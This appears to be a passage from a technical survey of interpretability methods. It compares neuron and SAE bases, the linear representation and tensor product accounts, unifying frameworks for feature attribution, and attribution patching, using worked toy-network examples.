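Neurons leave no error term to preserve or discard. Within the block, they are also trivially a bijective translation, since nothing changes. But a block usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so different combinations of neurons can add the same vector to the stream, just as different combinations of SAE features can. The neuron coordinates also don't describe attention heads.

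SAEs were supposed to compensate for their errors by needing fewer active units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, measured sparsity by ablation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

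That sparsity may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, with the share in the Gemma 3 family falling from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number they needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a researcher has to follow more of them to trace one prediction in a larger model.

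Tigges and colleagues also wrote descriptions of neurons and tested whether they could predict new behaviour. A judge model predicted from the description alone whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron.

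Chris Potts, a co-author of *Causal Abstraction*, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier, as *Media Monitor* reports. Given the later measurements, "hunch" is too harsh for the claim that many neurons are readable. But those measurements don't establish that neurons are the right variables for an algorithm, because they test predictions of when a neuron fires, not predictions of the output after a patch.

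### Accepting every coordinate system

Causal abstraction can describe all of these choices. Neurons, principal components, a probe's block and a DAS rotation are all bijective translations, and SAEs are approximate ones. *Causal Abstraction* deliberately defines features loosely, even allowing nonlinear translations, to avoid assuming that concepts are directions. It treats the claim that a particular set of features is useful as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

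The standard for refuting a proposed set of units comes from outside the causal framework. PCA selects for variation, probes for accuracy on labels, SAEs for sparse reconstruction, and DAS for agreement with an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Two groups could therefore study the same activations and report different units without contradicting each other. They could decide between those units for one task by fixing the algorithm and the number of coordinates, then comparing interchange intervention accuracy, but other coordinates might score higher for a different algorithm.

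Which coordinates work best also depends on their use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared single neurons with trained tools on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine any coordinates that help predict the labels, while a neuron's coordinate was fixed before the labels existed.

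## Can one hypothesis about representations explain why several methods work?

Causal abstraction accepts almost any coordinates, so it makes no general claim about what activations look like. Another way to unify methods starts with such a claim and derives the methods from it. The best-known candidate is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as a sum:

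h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation, and each c is the fixed vector of a concept that is present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs jump". If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the activation is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

If activations are sums like this, we should expect several methods to work. Steering adds another c to the sum. Training a probe finds weights that pick out one c from the others, and training an SAE estimates the whole list of vectors from many activations.

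### Reading directions and steering directions

However, "linear representation" has several meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three: word pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ by the same direction, a linear probe can measure a concept, and adding a vector can change it. Each meaning defines a vector, but the three vectors may differ.

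*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose we record one coordinate of an activation in units half the size, so its values double. The steering vector's entry for that coordinate must also double, but the probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. The two vectors can therefore match in one set of units and differ in another. Training doesn't determine the right units, because an opposite change to the vectors that score words can cancel a change to the final activations.

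Park and colleagues found a way to convert one kind of vector into the other. They study a language model's last activation, λ, which the model multiplies by a vector γ for each word to get that word's score. This gives

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

so the difference between the two word vectors already works as a probe for gender. A steering vector for gender has to raise these odds without changing, say, the odds of the French "roi" against "king". Its product with the reading direction for gender must be positive, and its product with the reading direction for language must be zero.

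For example, let the reading directions be (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for language. The vector (0.8, −0.6) meets both conditions, since its dot products with these directions are 0.8 and 0. Adding the gender reading direction instead would also shift the language reading by 0.6.

The conversion uses a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently:

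steering vector = Cov(γ)⁻¹ · reading direction

Cov(γ) measures how the coordinates of the word vectors vary together across the vocabulary. The formula relies on the assumption that, for a randomly chosen word, knowing whether it is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a woman. It also depends on a convenient choice among several inner products that the theory allows.

In tests on LLaMA-2, 26 of 27 concepts had a consistent direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the converted gender vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. These results cover only the final layer's activation, not the intermediate layers where most interpretability research takes place.

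The geometry is weaker evidence than the steering. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to concepts without natural opposites, such as "is an animal", and represent categories as polytopes (many-dimensional polygons). But according to a forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the perpendicular directions and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't.

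A fixed conversion may also be too simple. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose averaging the word vectors, weighted by the model's next-word probabilities, adding the probe vector to this average, and then finding the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that, among activations that give the probe a chosen reading, this method picks one that changes the output probabilities least. For a small step, it amounts to the formula above with each word weighted by its current probability instead of equally. The steering vector therefore depends on the context as well as the concept.

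### Why a plain sum loses order

A sum of concepts also has a more basic problem. If h is the sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7, the sequence 2, 7, 1 has exactly the same h, yet even a small network can learn to reverse such sequences. A tensor product representation (TPR), a scheme that Paul Smolensky published in 1990, binds each item (the filler) to its position (the role) before adding:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

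The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table of products. To keep the arithmetic short, let the fillers be the plain numbers 2, 1 and 7, and let the three roles be (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Then

2, 1, 7 → 2·(1, 0, 1) + 1·(1, 1, 0) + 7·(0, 1, 1) = (3, 8, 9)

2, 7, 1 → 2·(1, 0, 1) + 7·(1, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (9, 8, 3)

whereas adding the fillers alone gives 10 both times.

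Recovering an item, called unbinding, uses a vector whose dot product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with every other role. For the second position, this vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and its dot product with (3, 8, 9) is 1.5 + 4 − 4.5 = 1, which is the second item. Unbinding vectors exist for all the roles if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others.

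### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy let the network store this structure in any coordinates, by adding a matrix W and a constant b:

h = W · (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

They then derive four methods from the equation.

**Analogies.** In the example, changing the second item from 1 to 5 always adds 4·(1, 1, 0) = (4, 4, 0), whatever the other items are, so we can find this vector by subtracting the code for 3, 1, 0 from the code for 3, 5, 0. Adding it to (3, 8, 9) gives (7, 12, 9), which is the code for 2, 5, 7. The familiar analogy "king − man + woman ≈ queen" has the same form.

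**Patching.** If two sentences differ only in their subject, patching one activation into the other run makes a change of the same kind:

source value − base value = W · ((f_source − f_base) ⊗ r_subject)

**Probes.** A probe for the subject undoes W, unbinds the subject role, and compares the result with every possible filler. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single set of probe weights.

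An SAE feature such as "actor as subject" compares the unbound vector with only one filler. A dictionary is complete if it has one feature for every filler–role pair.

The reading and steering directions differ here too. The vector that reads the second item is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), while the one that changes it is (1, 1, 0). Adding the reading vector would raise the second item by 0.75 but also lower each of the others by 0.25.

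### How well the equation fits

To test the equation, Zhang and McCoy fitted its vectors, along with W and b, to the activations of trained networks. They began with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into one vector. Three types (a plain RNN, a GRU and an LSTM) learned to copy or reverse six numbers. On average, the equation accounted for 94% of the variation in the activations. When they replaced the real activation with the equation's output, the networks still produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time. For the reversing RNN, the equation accounted for only 83% of the variation, but every output was correct, so the rest of the variation wasn't necessary for the task.

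For larger models, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The fit was 90–94% for three embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector for uses such as search. It was only 64–74% for three language models, measured at the period. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is lower because training doesn't explicitly optimise the period's activation to represent the sentence. They give no substitution accuracy for these sentences, so it is unclear how much the variation the fit misses matters.

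The table compares some of the constructed probes and SAEs with trained ones. ModernBERT is an embedding model and Qwen3-8B is a language model. The trained SAEs here are supervised, so they also had a list of concepts to learn. Feature quality is the chance that a feature is more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it.

| Test | Trained | Constructed from the equation |
|---|---|---|
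| Probe, first item, reversing GRU | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| Probe, fifth item, copying LSTM | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| Probe, subject, ModernBERT | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Probe, object, Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| SAE, variation reconstructed, ModernBERT | 96.8% | 92.9% |
| SAE, variation reconstructed, Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| SAE, feature quality, Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 94.9% |

The constructed versions are usually close, but not always. The SAE reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for the equation than they seem, because the SAE receives the real activation and can pass along details that the equation doesn't predict. For Qwen3-8B, the equation fits only 71% of the variation, but the SAE built from it reconstructs 99%.

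Patching gave the closest match. In one prompt, a linguist will see a student, and the model has to identify who the student will be seen by. The other prompt replaces the linguist with an actor. Zhang and McCoy used the equation to construct one prompt's activation from the other's, and compared the effects of patching with constructed and real activations across layers and token positions. The two sets of effects correlated above 0.999 in all three language models. This is compatible with the weaker overall fit, because the equation was used only for the difference between the two subjects, and the rest came from a real activation.

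### Are the parts really shared?

All four derivations would also work if the network had a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, such as "1 in second place". The pairs would then be the concepts in the original linear sum. The constructed methods therefore support the claim that activations are sums over pairs, but not the claim that each pair is a product of a filler and a role. The overall fit doesn't support that second claim either, because the filler and role vectors in these experiments had at least as many coordinates as there were fillers and roles, so W could turn each pair into any vector.

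Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, faced the same issue with a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes read the board using 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. A TPR probe with 64 coordinates per square only rewrote those directions. But one with 52 coordinates per square reached 99% accuracy, while ordinary compression to the same number of parameters reached 85%. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, far more than in control experiments. Lee and colleagues conclude that the directions share structure, but they don't claim that the model represents the board as a TPR.

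A more direct test is to predict a pair that was missing from the fit. A TPR can do this by combining a known filler with a known role, but unrelated pair vectors would give no basis for a prediction. Zhang and McCoy left out one number at each position, such as 2 in first place, and then tested sequences containing those pairs. Substitution accuracy averaged 94%, ranging from 100% for both RNNs to 82% for the copying GRU. For embedding models, the fit was 95% on sentences with unfamiliar pairs and 97% on ordinary test sentences, but nearly all the sentences with unfamiliar pairs also contained two familiar ones. McCoy and colleagues report that such predictions also succeed when a noun appears in a role it never had during fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject.

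### What would count against it

The TPR account predicts the results of analogies, probes and patches from one fit, which a shared notation does not do. It can also predict where a method will do badly. For example, the constructed probe for the reversing GRU's first item was almost exactly as inaccurate as the trained probe.

That failure also shows that the TPR form doesn't guarantee a working linear probe. If the roles are the single numbers 100, 10 and 1, the sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes 217. A suitable decoder can still recover the sequence, but no weighted sum can extract the middle digit. The account therefore explains the success of linear probes only when the roles are also linearly independent.

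The easiest prediction to refute is that changing one item shifts the activation by the same vector in every context. If replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject required a different vector for each verb, the equation with subject, verb and object roles would be wrong. Repeated failures on unseen pairs would also be evidence against shared fillers and roles. The copying GRU's 82% is a mild example of such a failure.

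Researchers also have to supply the roles, and some choices fail. McCoy and colleagues found that numbering letters from the left described a reversing GRU poorly, while numbering them from both ends was almost perfect. Labelling each letter by its neighbours did worse than numbering from both ends, even though it used 729 roles instead of 21. But a failed choice refutes only that set of roles, and someone can always propose another. If a role could include everything else in the sequence, the equation could fit almost anything, so the hypothesis is testable only if the roles stay simple.

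Fixed sentence templates make it easy to guess the roles. McCoy and colleagues also tested seven language models on sentences with varied grammar. Roles based on word order worked better than roles based on syntax, so the period's activation seems to record mainly the order of the words. They also replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations for the variable parts of its prompts, at every layer, in arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks. They report that the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. But researchers can specify the structure of these tasks in advance, which is much harder to do for ordinary text.

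## How far do feature attribution methods reduce to one formula?

The tensor product account starts with a claim about what activations contain and derives methods from it. Attribution researchers have mostly started instead with the scores that existing methods produce and looked for a formula that covers them all. Four proposals of this kind appeared between 2017 and 2023. They differ in which methods they cover and in what they treat as distinguishing one method from another.

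### Scoring the toy network

In the toy network, the run h = (1, 1, 2, 1) gives y = 6, and the reference values, all 0, give y = 0. An attribution method scores each of the four values for its contribution to that difference. Below, f is the network, x is the list of actual values and b is the list of reference values.

Occlusion replaces one value at a time with its reference value and records how far the output falls:

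a_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b_i)

This is the same as ablation, so the output falls by the same amounts as in the earlier ablations: 5 for h1, 2 for h2, 1 for h3 and 0 for h4. These scores add up to 8, more than the 6 to be explained, because the product 2·h1·h2 is zero when either factor is zero and so counts towards both scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. All values start at their references and switch to their actual values one at a time. A value's score is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order. Switching h1 adds 3 if h2 is still at 0 and 5 if h2 has already switched, so its score is 4. Switching h2 adds 0 or 2, so its score is 1. The general formula is

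a_i = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every S that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Integrated gradients moves all the values together, in a straight line from the references to the actual values, and averages the gradient on the way:

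a_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_i at b + t·(x − b)) dt

At a fraction t of the way, h = (t, t, 2t, t). The slope for h1 is 3 + 2t, which averages 4, and the slope for h2 is 2t, which averages 1. The slope for h3 is 1 until h3 reaches its ceiling halfway, and 0 after that. Its average slope of 0.5, times the distance of 2, gives h3 a score of 1.

A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each value by the slope at the end of the path and ignores the rest of the path. It assigns h3 an attribution of zero because h3 is above its ceiling there, where the slope is zero.

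| Method | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients both have a property called completeness:

a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n = f(x) − f(b)

For Shapley values, this holds because the changes along any one order add up to the whole difference, so their averages do too. For integrated gradients, the slopes times the distances moved give the change in output over each small step, and these changes add up to the whole difference.

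### Additive scores and removed features

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee pointed out that several methods produce explanations of the same form, a sum with one term per feature:

g(z) = a_0 + a_1·z_1 + a_2·z_2 + …

Here z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) restates Lundberg and Lee's main theorem that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a feature at its reference value must score zero, and a feature that adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever else is present, must score at least as high in the first model. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a weighted linear fit to the outputs for every possible set of present features gives exactly the Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, estimates these values by fitting to a sample of those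 sets.

The theorem gives a reason to prefer one set of scores, but it leaves open the choice of v, which determines what "absent" means. We can set absent features to their reference values, as above, or average over the values they usually take given the features that are present. Averaging avoids impossible combinations such as h1 = 0 with h4 = 1, but it can give credit to a value that the network ignores. For example, suppose that absent values are 0 unless a present value determines them. Because h4 = 1 implies h1 = 1, the two become interchangeable. Each then has a Shapley value of 1.83, with 1.33 for h2 and 1 for h3, and the total is still 6. Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute over which option to use. Critics of averaging object that it confuses association with causation, while critics of reference values object that they involve testing models on inputs that never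 occur.

Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, makes this choice part of a framework that sorts 26 methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. A companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), observes that every such method is based on a set function like v. For the toy network with reference values of 0, this function gives 3 for h1 alone, 0 for h2 alone, and 5 for the two together, while h3 always adds 1 and h4 never adds anything. Occlusion and Shapley values differ only in how they use this function to summarise each feature's influence, so their disagreement about h1 does not come from how they remove it.

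Integrated gradients fits this scheme less easily, because it uses the model's gradients at points where every feature is partly present, and the set function isn't defined at those points.

### A simple model fitted nearby

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought gradient methods and removal methods together by treating both as fits. Each method replaces the network f with a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, that imitates f on inputs near x:

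g* = the g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over a neighbourhood of x

The weights of g* are the attribution scores. Eight methods then differ in their neighbourhood and in what g has to match.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus random noise | output |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | gradient |
| Plain gradient | x plus noise that shrinks to nothing | gradient |
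| Integrated gradients | x scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient |
| Gradient × input | x scaled by a number very close to 1 | gradient |
| LIME | random features set to zero, exponential weighting | output |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley weighting | output |
| Occlusion | one feature singled out at a time | output |

The gradient rows follow because the mean of a set of gradients is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to them. Fitting one set of weights to the gradients along a line therefore gives their average, and integrated gradients multiplies that average by the input.

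The framework also separates scores that measure slope from scores that measure contribution. For the function 3·x at x = 2, the three methods that add noise return the slope, 3, and the other five return the contribution, 6. Han and colleagues recommend slope scores for continuous data because they recover the model's weights when the model is linear. Recovering the weights is a reasonable test for someone who wants slopes, but it puts methods designed to measure contributions at a disadvantage.

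They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that unless f is as simple as g, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. For example, the slope of h3 is 0 near 2 but averages 0.5 between 0 and 2, so no single number describes both ranges. In an experiment with a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features, the best methods depended on the test. Setting the lowest-ranked features to zero favoured LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input, while adding noise to those features favoured SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

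Several well-known methods fall outside the framework, including DeepLIFT, which passes scores back from layer to layer, and Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image.

### Dividing up the interactions

Both of those appear in the broadest single formula. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, split a network's output into solo effects, which depend on one feature, and interaction effects, which need several features at once. In the toy network, the 6 consists of a solo effect of 3 for h1, a solo effect of 1 for h3, and an interaction of 2 between h1 and h2. Every score is then a weighted sum:

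a_i = Σ w_ij · solo(j) + Σ w_iS · interaction(S)

The first sum runs over features j and the second over sets S of two or more features. Each weight is the share of an effect that goes to feature i.

The effects come from a Taylor expansion around the reference values, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of products of powers. The corner in min(h3, 1) rules out such an expansion for the toy network. But Deng and colleagues prove that their interaction effects equal a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which requires only masking:

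interaction(h1, h2) = v(h1, h2) − v(h1) − v(h2) + v(nothing) = 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2

The three main methods all credit each feature with its solo effect and differ only in how they assign interactions. For the interaction 2·h1·h2, occlusion gives the full 2 to h1 and again to h2. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the participating features, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to each feature's power in the Taylor term. These two methods agree on 2·h1·h2 because both powers are 1.

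Shapley values and integrated gradients give different scores if that term is replaced with 2·h1²·h2. Since h1 is 0 or 1 in every masked run, no masked output changes, so occlusion and Shapley values stay the same. Integrated gradients now gives h1 two-thirds of the interaction, and the scores for h1 and h2 become 4.33 and 0.67. Neither division is an error. Shapley values split the interaction equally because the effect needs both h1 and h2, while integrated gradients gives h1 more because the output is more sensitive to h1 along the path.

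The entry for gradient × input fits the formula less well. Deng and colleagues describe it as a single first-order solo effect, but they measure the slope at the input, while the other expansions start from the reference values. At the reference values, the first-order terms for h1, h2 and h3 would be 3, 0 and 2, not the 5, 2 and 0 in the table. A direct calculation gives a better rule for smooth functions with reference values of 0. Gradient × input multiplies each Taylor term by the feature's power in it, and integrated gradients divides that product by the sum of all the powers in the term. This rule isn't in the paper, but it puts both methods in the same expansion.

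Deng and colleagues also checked seven of their formulas numerically, using only first- and second-order terms. The errors were at most 2.69% for a small network trained on handwritten digits. This was a fairly easy test because the reference values were the input plus random noise, and an expansion is more accurate over short distances.

They then use the formula to judge methods. Each feature should receive all of its own solo effect, and each interaction should be fully divided among only the features involved, without double counting. Shapley values, integrated gradients and one version of DeepLIFT meet these principles. Occlusion fails because it assigns a total of 4 to an interaction worth 2. But occlusion is right about the effect of removing h1, since the output falls by 5 when h1 is set to 0. The principles apply only if the aim is to divide up a total.

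With unrestricted weights, the formula could produce any scores. For example, a weight of 2 on h1's solo effect would give the idle h4 a score of 6. The formula is informative because each method has a fixed rule for setting the weights, and these rules predict when methods will agree. With the same reference values, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients must agree on any model without interactions. If the features in each interaction have equal powers, Shapley values and integrated gradients must still agree. But applying the rules requires knowing the interactions. A model with 20 features has over a million sets of features that might interact, and measuring them all by masking takes as many runs as computing exact Shapley values. For a real network, it is therefore easier to use the formula to explain a disagreement than to predict one.

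### The disagreement problem

In early 2022, before the last two unifications appeared, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often methods conflict in practice. The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Nearly all of them thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

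The experiments compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used criminal-risk records with 7 features, German credit applications with 20, news sentences and photographs. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

On the two tabular datasets, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. For a neural network trained on the criminal-risk records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated on multiple predictions. On news sentences, LIME's correlations with the other methods were 0.4–0.6 and KernelSHAP's were 0.2–0.4. On photographs, the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90 when they scored whole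 regions, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

The function-approximation framework accounts for the tabular results, since it classes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as methods that return slopes and the other two as methods that return contributions. Han and colleagues found the same groups in their own experiments. But their paper came out a few months after the disagreement study and shares two of its authors, so the framework explained a known pattern rather than predicting it. The news results fit less well. Integrated gradients should resemble LIME and KernelSHAP, yet it correlated more closely with the other gradient methods. However, the grouping was meant for continuous data, and words are not continuous. The framework also gives no estimate of how large a disagreement will be. LIME and KernelSHAP differ only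 in how they weight masked inputs, yet they disagreed far less on photographs than on sentences.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they handled conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Five choices behind a score

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey traced such conflicts to five choices that researchers often leave unstated:

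- Value function: what does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- Reference: what is the input being compared with?
- Path: which route leads from the reference to the input?
- Perturbation distribution: which altered inputs count as nearby?
- Conservation rule: what quantity do the layers pass back towards the input?

Changing one of them can redistribute the scores. If the reference value of h2 is 1 instead of 0, the toy network's reference output is still 0, because h1's reference value is 0. But h2 no longer changes along the path, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 0, and the scores become 5, 0, 1 and 0. They still add up to 6, but they now explain the change from a state in which only h1 was missing, rather than both factors.

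Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their choices. Their formal statement includes the first four choices but omits the conservation rule. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their value functions and references, and then measuring the approximation error in each. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

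This advice is sound for anyone who sees two conflicting charts and doesn't know how they were made, but it is too strong as a general principle. When the formula for each method is known, a disagreement between methods can measure a property of the model. For example, occlusion and Shapley values use different sets of altered inputs, and occlusion's scores for the toy network exceed the total by 2 because h1 and h2 interact. In a model without interactions, the two methods would give identical scores.

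### What the scores cannot settle

Even if attribution methods agreed, they might not answer a user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions about small changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan application. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

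Two models with a single feature x show the problem. For both, the reference value is 0 and the input is 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the feature to get a score of 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

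The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function further away until the score takes any desired value. This requires a reference that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to include the bent versions, as neural networks usually are. For a test that uses only the scores to tell two local behaviours apart, the theorem states

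specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the test's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour. Random guessing already achieves equality.

This theorem concerns what users can infer from methods that have both of its properties, and such methods exist. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, which is a different claim.

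Because the guarantee is about the worst model in the class, trained networks could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested whether one could tell from the scores if a feature should go up or down, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Estimated Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

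The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods are reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, which isn't complete, but occlusion scores still describe only the replacement that the researcher made. A user can always run the model on altered inputs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The theorem shows that a fair division of the difference from a distant reference need not describe what happens close to the input, but it doesn't undermine completeness as a way of dividing up a total.

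*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations of single predictions in general. When the model is complex, these explanations reveal nothing definite about its decision function unless someone also shows that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated ("complete" here describes a ranking, not a sum of scores). The proof requires only that equally good models can rely on different features. For example, retraining the toy network could produce a version that uses h4 wherever the original used h1. The two versions give identical outputs on normal runs, but Shapley values with reference values of 0 give the score of 4 to h1 in the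 original and to h4 in the retrained version. Averaging over the usual values of absent features would instead give h1 and h4 a score of 1.83 each in both versions. This would remove the instability, but the scores would no longer show which feature each version uses.

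## When does a gradient score equal the effect of a patch?

Attribution methods compare an input with a reference, while patching compares a base run with a source run. If the source values serve as the reference, both methods consider the same change, and a gradient can estimate the effect of a patch without running it. Attribution patching works this way. Its accuracy depends on how the output behaves between the base and source values.

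### One slope in place of a patch

Let F(a) be the output of the base run after a researcher sets one site to a and lets the later layers recompute. If b is the site's base value and s is its source value, the effect of the patch has a Taylor expansion:

F(s) − F(b) = g·(s − b) + ½(s − b)ᵀH(s − b) + remainder

Here g is the gradient at b, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term.

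Suppose every value in the toy network's source run is 0. Attribution patching is then the same calculation as gradient × input, and exact patching is the same as occlusion. Both give a fall in y of 5 for h1 and 2 for h2. For h3, which is above its ceiling, the estimated fall is 0 but the true fall is 1. If the two runs are swapped, the estimate for h3 is too high instead of too low. The slope at h3 = 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of patching in a 2 is a rise of 2, but y rises by only 1.

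The estimate is exact when the slope at the base value equals the average slope between the base and source values. This is always true when the output is linear in the patched value, however large the change. With h2 fixed at 1, y is linear in h1, so the estimate is exact even for a patch that sets h1 to 100. But the condition covers only one site at a time. Patching h1 and h2 to 0 together lowers y by 5, while the two separate estimates add up to 7.

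### Where a transformer bends

Much of a transformer is linear. The residual stream adds vectors, and an attention head takes a weighted sum, which is linear as long as its attention weights stay fixed. The attention weights are a common source of error. Softmax computes them from scores, and it flattens out when one token's score is far ahead. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 6, which gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.998. A patch that reverses the difference lowers this weight by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. *AtP* (2024) fixes this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the later steps.

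*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) cites Neel Nanda's explanation of why attribution patching, which he introduced, does badly on the residual stream. Activations there are large, and LayerNorm divides each vector by a measure of its spread. Replacing the whole vector can change that divisor considerably. Nanda also found poor estimates for the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, which acts as an extension of the model's token embeddings.

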